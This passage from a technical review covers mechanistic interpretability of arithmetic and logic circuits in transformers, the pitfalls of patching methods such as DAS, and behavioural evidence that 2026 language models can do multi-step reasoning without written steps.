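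Attention can supply these products, since attention weights multiply the information that a head copies. The network gives each possible answer $c$ the logit

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is highest for the right answer.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the Clock algorithm and tested whether other networks use it. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. Networks with constant attention can't use attention to multiply, but they also reached perfect accuracy, and many also arranged the numbers in circles.

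These networks average the two points. The average of the points at 30° and 90° lies in the direction of 60°, half the angle of the right answer, and the MLP block doubles it to 120°. Zhong and colleagues named this the Pizza algorithm because the answer depends on which slice of the circle contains the average. Its logits are

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

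The first factor, which is missing from the Clock formula, depends on the difference between the inputs. The further apart the two points are, the closer their average is to the centre and the weaker the signal. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the network can't use the average to distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by restricting the networks to one circle at a time. The accuracy of a network with constant attention fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while that of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The full network compensates for these failures by using several circles with different spacings,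 so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the Clock algorithm, but perfect accuracy and numbers arranged in a circle are not enough to infer that another network does. The two algorithms also don't cover every case. Among the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles.

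### What the MLP computes

Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP block doubles the angle by running it on every possible input, which doesn't explain how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that it approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c).$$

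ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron has its own offset $\phi$ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the trained weights, the offset on a neuron's output is almost exactly twice the offset on its input, as the formula requires. The offsets are also spread roughly evenly around the circle. In the most closely studied network, with 512 neurons, the sum of the rectangles differs from the true integral by 3–5%.

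In the same analysis, the Clock formula fits the network's full logits better than the Pizza formula does, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 compared with 0.86, even though the network has constant attention. This happens because a second, weaker signal at twice the main frequency adds a term proportional to $-\cos w(a-b)\cos w(a+b-c)$. The table shows what each formula contributes to the correct answer's logit on a 12-hour clock, before scaling.

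| Difference between inputs | Clock | Pizza | Second signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second signal helps most where the Pizza signal is weakest, so the sum of the two signals depends less on the difference between the inputs and looks more like the Clock's output. Someone who classified the network by its logits alone would therefore identify the wrong algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles with this doubled frequency but thought they mattered little for the network's predictions.

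### Many explanations of one tiny network

Different explanations can also fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a network computing XOR that each gave the right answer for every input after everything else had been removed. On average, each circuit allowed 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR has many algorithms. For example, one combines "at least one input is 1" with "both are 1", and another combines "only the first is 1" with "only the second is 1". They tested two candidates and found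 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps for which network and algorithm agree), including at least one for each algorithm.

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

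Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control a network. That is reasonable for many purposes, but a claim that a network computes an intermediate result is about what happens inside it. The claim is well supported if every explanation that fits the test results includes this intermediate result and they differ only in where it is stored. If some of them leave it out, the claim remains unsettled.

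XOR is also an unusually weak test because it has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise the researchers added. In an arithmetic chain, swapping in a different value of b should produce one specific answer out of 23, and a researcher can repeat the swap on thousands of problems. This should rule out many more explanations, though nobody can count how many remain in a realistic transformer. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

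### Patches that open an unused route

Most of the patches in earlier sections replace a whole vector or the whole output of an attention head. To show that one direction within a vector represents b, a researcher has to patch only that direction. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds the direction by training, usually with a reward for producing the predicted answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed by a route the network doesn't normally use.

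Their simplest example is a network with one input $x$ and three hidden units, which hold $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but is always 0, so only the third carries the input's value to the output. The table shows what happens when activations from a run with input 5 replace those in a run with input 1.

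| What the patch replaces | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| All three units | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch changes the first two units by equal amounts so that their sum matches its value in the other run, which is 5. The difference in the disconnected unit thus activates the dormant one, and the patch produces the expected output even though the third unit still holds 1.

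Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model completed sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the patches were meant to weaken its preference for the right name. Patching the full activation of one MLP layer strengthened this preference by 8%. Patching a single learned direction in the same layer weakened it by 46.7%, but only by 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction with no connection to the output. Patching a learned direction in the residual stream weakened the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after the same removal. Further experiments suggested that the model normally uses this direction.

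In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the removal test can reject a good explanation. When they apply it to the third unit of the three-unit network, which carries the signal, only 20% of the effect remains. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40%, so it scores better than the unit that carries the signal. If the remaining part is rescaled to unit length, as in an ordinary patch, both keep their full effect and the test can't distinguish between them. Wu and colleagues also note that the patch in GPT-2's MLP layer changed which name the model chose only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything.

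These are fair criticisms of the test, but they don't explain why one direction had a large effect when the full activation had almost none. The layer may contain two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect directions like this one in every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned directions with patches of the whole vector on a much larger scale, using DAS to learn directions at 18,221 places in six small language models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at about 90% of these places, mostly because the training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Training the direction to match the effect the network itself produces removed most of the excess.

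They recommend reporting the whole-vector effect next to every learned one. If only the learned direction has an effect, that effect is not evidence that the network uses that place. But the comparison can't settle every case. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has the same effect as patching all the units. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% versus 123.6%).

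The small-network results in earlier sections mostly avoid this problem. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped entire head outputs in the path-finding network, so there was no training step that could select a direction with an exaggerated effect.

### When the map does the work

DAS normally looks only for straight directions, so its map between network and algorithm is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, essentially any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output.

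Suppose the hypothetical network that adds up 3, 2 and 4 without computing b has a different vector at the question mark for every problem. A complex map could identify the problem from the vector, calculate that b is 5, and re-express the vector with 5 as one coordinate. When a researcher changes this coordinate to 7, the map can translate the result back into a vector that makes the network answer 11. The network would pass every such test, even though only the map computes b.

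Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using the same name task in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The most complex map, an eight-layer neural network, achieved near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the map matched it to the algorithm from the start. This is a separate and more practical warning than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task and so doesn't predict this result.

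Requiring a linear map removes much of this freedom, and the linear scores roughly followed the largest model's ability as it trained. But a linear map can miss a value that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma in their paper's title, and they admit they have no formal argument for how complex a map to allow. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

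The best reply comes from one of their own experiments, in which the complex map scored poorly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in its training data. It had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the algorithm's variable. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will work on new inputs.

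### Testing the methods themselves

Researchers can test a method on a network whose algorithm they know. Tracr compiles a program into transformer weights, and InterpBench provides networks trained to follow specified circuits. If a method indicates step-by-step calculation in a network built to add all the numbers at once, the method is wrong. But a method that works on these known networks may still fail on an ordinary one, which can contain backup heads or leftover heuristics.

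Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added extra pathways to ordinary pre-trained models. These pathways are inactive on every test sentence, so they don't change the model's normal answers, but an intervention can activate them. By switching the pathways off, they could tell exactly which patches had depended on them.

DAS easily found the planted pathways. When the model had to choose between "he" and "she", 81–100% of DAS's successful patches got most of their effect from these pathways when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Checking whether the patched vector resembled a natural one did not help identify the patches that worked for the wrong reason, because on this task they tended to be closer to natural vectors than the others.

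A better check was to force later neurons back into the range seen on ordinary inputs and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This identified the misleading patches well when individual neurons had left their normal range, but not reliably when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range, though the check could have missed hidden pathways that relied only on unusual combinations of values.

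A less demanding control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. If the method finds the algorithm there too, finding it in the trained network is weak evidence that the network uses it. Like the control tasks for probes, this shows how much the method can achieve by itself. It doesn't show whether a trained network uses a particular activation, so it can only supplement the whole-vector comparison.

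New inputs are most useful when they differ from the old ones in a way that matters. The complex maps of Sutter and colleagues did well on new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names were new. Even this kind of test misses some errors, because a direction that pushes every answer too far will do so on new prompts too. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested learned directions on new prompts about facts, they still found exaggerated effects in 223 of 224 cases.

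An explanation may also hold only for the kind of input researchers used to develop it. Brinkmann and colleagues, for example, analysed only backward edge lists. Repeating their swaps on shuffled lists would show whether the same positions serve the same function there. The label "dormant" also depends on the inputs, since a pathway that is inactive on every problem in one test set may be regularly active on another.

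## What does this imply for claims that a model reasons?

"The model reasons" can mean at least five things, and good evidence for one can be irrelevant to another. The table applies each meaning to chains such as "a=3, b=a+2, c=b+4, c?".

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Cheapest observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves this distribution of problems | Accuracy on new problems from the same generator, next to the guessing rate | More errors on a fresh sample than the claim allows |
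| It follows the rule across distributions | High accuracy after the generator, line order and surface cues change, and on problems where known shortcuts fail | One type of problem within the claimed range on which accuracy collapses, such as chains that subtract a variable |
| It represents the intermediate results | A probe that reads b at a stated place on new problems, and does much worse on a network with random weights | The probe does no better than guessing (if the claim is that b is linearly readable there) |
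| It uses them | Swapping in another value of b changes the answer to match | The answer stays the same when a researcher swaps b at the stated place |
| It runs this algorithm over this range | Matching swaps for every variable in the algorithm, at every length and order claimed, with rival algorithms excluded | A swap within the range that reliably gives an answer the algorithm doesn't predict |

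Accuracy on one distribution is the easiest claim to establish. A model with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting 300 new problems right in a row, so 300 correct answers are good evidence that its error rate is below 1%. They are much weaker evidence about rare types of problem. Only 1 in 256 of Lin and colleagues' five-step problems subtracts a variable in every possible line. A model that always failed on these problems and never on others would have a 31% chance of answering all 300 correctly.

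The claims don't build on each other in order. The exact sign rule for arithmetic chains gives the right answer across distributions without representing b, while a network could compute b correctly, use it, and then get the last addition wrong. The working definition of genuine multi-step reasoning requires more than right answers across distributions, but it doesn't require identifying the exact algorithm.

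### From small networks to language models

One small network can refute a general claim about transformers. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding network is good evidence against the view that next-token training never produces multi-step reasoning. Proofs about depth also apply to large models that meet their assumptions. It is much riskier to infer that a large model uses the same mechanism as a small one.

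Such an inference usually rests on the universality hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes as the claim that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. But a two-layer network trained only on symbolic chains is not very similar to a language model trained on text, so the hypothesis doesn't cover this case even if it is true. And Li and colleagues' networks, which track reshuffled objects, sometimes learned different algorithms when only the order of their training data differed.

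*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) compared small and large models on a logic task. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E" and the facts "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true", then asks for the value of C. The model sees a few worked examples and has to write a short proof, which here starts with "A is true". The first word is the hardest part, because the model must already have found the rule about C and the fact that makes C true. On this version, Mistral-7B wrote about 70% of the proofs correctly and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B got 86% on a version that also includes "and".

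To find the circuit, the researchers changed the question from C to E, so that the proof should start with D. They then patched single attention heads from the changed problem into the original. In Gemma-2-9B, the heads that pushed the prediction towards D fell into four groups.

| Group | Example in layer | What the heads do | Share of attention on the expected place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19 | Find the rule that ends with the variable in question | Over 85% |
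| Rule-moving | 23 | Carry this information to where the answer begins | About 50% |
| Fact-processing | 26 | Read the sentence with the relevant fact | About 60% |
| Decision | 30 | Pick the variable that starts the proof | About 80% |

The circuit's 13 heads preserved 94% of the model's preference for the right answer when the outputs of all the other heads were replaced with those from the changed problem. Without the fact-processing heads, 17% remained, and without any of the other groups the model preferred the wrong answer.

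This is good evidence that Gemma-2-9B computes and uses an intermediate result, namely which rule the question is about. The evidence is narrow, though, because each question requires only one rule. Hong and colleagues leave longer chains to future work.

Hong and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on the task. These were nearly perfect but worked differently from the language models. In the small networks, a partial answer was already linearly readable after the second layer, and the same components processed facts and wrote the proof. The language models did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question, and then used separate heads for separate steps. Based on the small networks, Hong and colleagues had expected something else. The difference may not be due to size, because the small networks were trained only on this task. Still, a description of Gemma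 based on the three-layer network would have been wrong.

### Circuits in models that write their steps

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied longer deductions in five language models that write out each step. At each step, the model has to choose a fact, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. The researchers patched attention heads between problems in which one of these choices should differ. For each choice, about 3% of a model's heads (30 of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B) accounted for most of the effect. Patching these heads restored nearly all of the original preference for the choices of fact and rule, and about 60–85% for the decision whether to add another fact.

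Switching off the heads for all three choices together, about 3% of all heads, reduced the share of correct steps on the researchers' synthetic problems from about 50% in Llama-3.1-8B and 65% in Qwen3-8B to nearly zero. Switching off random heads in the same layers did much less damage. The models still wrote in the right format after they lost the ability to choose correct steps, so a well-formed derivation is by itself poor evidence of reasoning.

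Nguyen and colleagues switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero. This also hurt the models' performance on general-knowledge questions, though less severely, so some of the collapse may come from general damage to the models.

Thirty heads may be enough to choose the next fact, but the experiments don't identify the algorithm they use. The worked examples in the prompt followed a particular search order, such as breadth-first search, which explores all nearby options before going further. Heads that responded to this order had weaker effects, which also varied between models and prompts. So the study gives much stronger evidence that particular heads are important for each choice than that the models run breadth-first search.

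*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, by Kim, Valentino and Freitas, reports a circuit that suppresses the middle term in syllogisms. In "All A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are...", the middle term is B, and suppressing it makes C a more likely answer. But a mechanism that did only this would also favour C after "All A are B, all C are B", where "all A are C" doesn't follow. Invalid syllogisms are therefore an important test of whether such a circuit follows the logical rule.

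Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose a three-stage algorithm for continuing patterns such as ABA, in which the third word repeats the first. Attention heads in the early layers turn words into abstract variables according to which words match. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in later layers retrieve the word it represents. This would explain how a model can continue a pattern with unfamiliar words. The proposal is weaker evidence about long deductions, in which each step depends on the previous conclusion.

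### Two-step questions without the shortcut

Language models can also answer questions by combining facts from their training data, but it is hard to rule out that they used a shortcut. To answer "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?", a model could first find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. It could also guess the United States because Johansson is American.

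Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two steps inside models, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether mentioning the song increased the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, its singer. Then they checked whether stronger recall made the model better at using what it knew about Wonder's mother. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second, and larger models improved only on the first. Results varied widely by type of question, and for some types the models seemed to take both steps on more than 80% of prompts.

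In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe an evaluation in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the questions no longer allowed the shortcut of directly associating the first entity with the answer.

Invented facts offer stricter control because the models cannot have seen the combined answers before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments that fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

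Wang and colleagues' small network suggests a possible explanation. It could use a fact as the second step only if it had been trained to use that fact that way, and a language model's training data contains real facts in many more roles than invented ones. If this is the reason, language models should do well when the real fact comes second and badly when it comes first. Only testing this prediction on the large model can show whether it fails for the same reason as the small one.

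### Answers without written steps in 2026

Later models do much better on this kind of question. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* uses questions that link facts through numbers, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The linked facts are mostly unrelated, so direct associations should rarely help. Always guessing the most common answer would give less than 5% accuracy. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones, compared with 60% and 34% for Gemini 3 Pro. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions.

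Gemini's scores depend partly on the filler that Greenblatt added after each question, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini got 46% and 18%. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Brinkmann and colleagues' network used spare positions to prepare pieces of a path, and Gemini may do something similar, but nobody has shown this. Gemini has no setting that turns off written reasoning, so Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if it came with visible reasoning. This leaves a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

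Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included a table of the possible facts for each step, and repeated the problem and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. A failure on a factual question is therefore weak evidence that a model can't take that many steps.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, appears to go further. Rohan Subramani compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. In one group of questions, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question describes the city less directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over 20 or 50 attempts.

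| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20 | 0 |

Astra's accuracy falls each time the question requires another fact. A shortcut straight to the element would be less likely to produce this pattern, since the answer is the same in all four versions. However, repeated attempts at one question are weaker evidence than attempts at many different questions, and the longer wording could also lower accuracy. Subramani estimates that Astra manages about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

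*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63% on a separate lookup task with up to ten steps. The same post also estimates how long a person would need for tasks that Astra can do half the time without written steps. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with an earlier figure of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The new estimate is rough because the researchers assumed that Astra would score zero on some longer, hypothetical benchmarks. They needed this assumption because Astra solved 10 of the 37 real ones almost completely.

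This is a sharp change. With data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributed most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. But the time a person needs doesn't measure how many sequential steps a model takes. A calculation can take a person half an hour because it has many parts, but a network can do those parts in parallel. Astra still often fails on chains of facts that Subramani thinks an informed person could follow in under two minutes.

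It is also unclear how much computation Astra does before its first word. Latent Space, an AI publication, calls it "lightly looped", which suggests it runs some layers more than once. Subramani suspects looping helps because it gives the model several chances to retrieve a fact. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, which Subramani doesn't consider a real explanation. If Astra does loop, depth limits from small networks apply to the number of layers it runs, which can be larger than the number it stores.

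All of these 2026 results are behavioural. They make it likely that recent models combine facts without writing anything down, but they don't identify the intermediate results or show how the models use them.

### Is behaviour enough?

Under a behavioural standard, a model reasons, whatever happens inside it, if it solves enough varied and unfamiliar problems, including ones designed so that the known shortcuts fail. The argument for this standard is that people already attribute reasoning to one another without inspecting anyone's brain.

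The philosopher Ned Block gave a classic objection in 1981. A machine that looked up every reply in an enormous table could behave just like an intelligent person without being intelligent. Defenders of the behavioural standard can answer that no such table could exist in practice. Suppose an arithmetic chain starts with a number from 0 to 22, and each of five further lines adds a number, subtracts a number or subtracts the latest variable from a number. There are

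$$23 \times (3 \times 23)^5 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{10}$$

such chains, far too many for a small network to store one by one. If it answers nearly all of them correctly, it must have found some compact method. But the sign rule is also compact, so this argument excludes the table without showing that the network computes each variable in turn.

Computer-checked proofs are the strongest support for the behavioural standard. If a proof is written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a computer can check every step. When an AI system settles an open problem with a Lean proof, it can't have recalled an existing proof, and plausible but invalid steps would fail the check. Such a proof is decisive evidence that the system can help produce a valid and original chain of deduction, and a circuit analysis would not strengthen that evidence.

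The check is the same no matter who or what wrote the proof, so passing it doesn't show how the system found the steps. Later lines of a proof depend logically on earlier ones, but the system could have chosen a conclusion first and then tried many supporting steps until one passed. Writing a long proof also takes many forward passes, so the proof is no evidence of how many steps the system can carry out in a single pass.

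Supporters of a mechanistic standard, such as Pan and colleagues, value mechanistic research because it can show whether models "truly perform step-by-step reasoning or rely on shallow shortcuts". Knowing the mechanism also helps predict failures that no test has yet covered. For instance, Brinkmann and colleagues' analysis gives reason to expect errors on larger trees, which the network's high accuracy on the original trees could not have revealed.

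But a mechanistic standard is hard to meet. Several explanations can fit the same intervention results, and outsiders can't inspect the internals of the strongest commercial models. Applied strictly, the standard would also prevent anyone from saying that people reason until neuroscientists had traced the steps in a brain.

Much of the disagreement is about whether "reasons" describes what a system can do or how it does it. Someone who needs a correct proof can rely on a proof checker, but someone who monitors a model by reading its written steps needs to know whether those steps produce its answers, and how much the model can work out without them. Behavioural tests can settle part of the second question. If a model reliably answered new four-step questions without writing anything down, and had no plausible shortcut, that would refute the claim that a model needs to write its reasoning.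 Failure would not establish the claim, since the model may only have failed to recall one of the facts.
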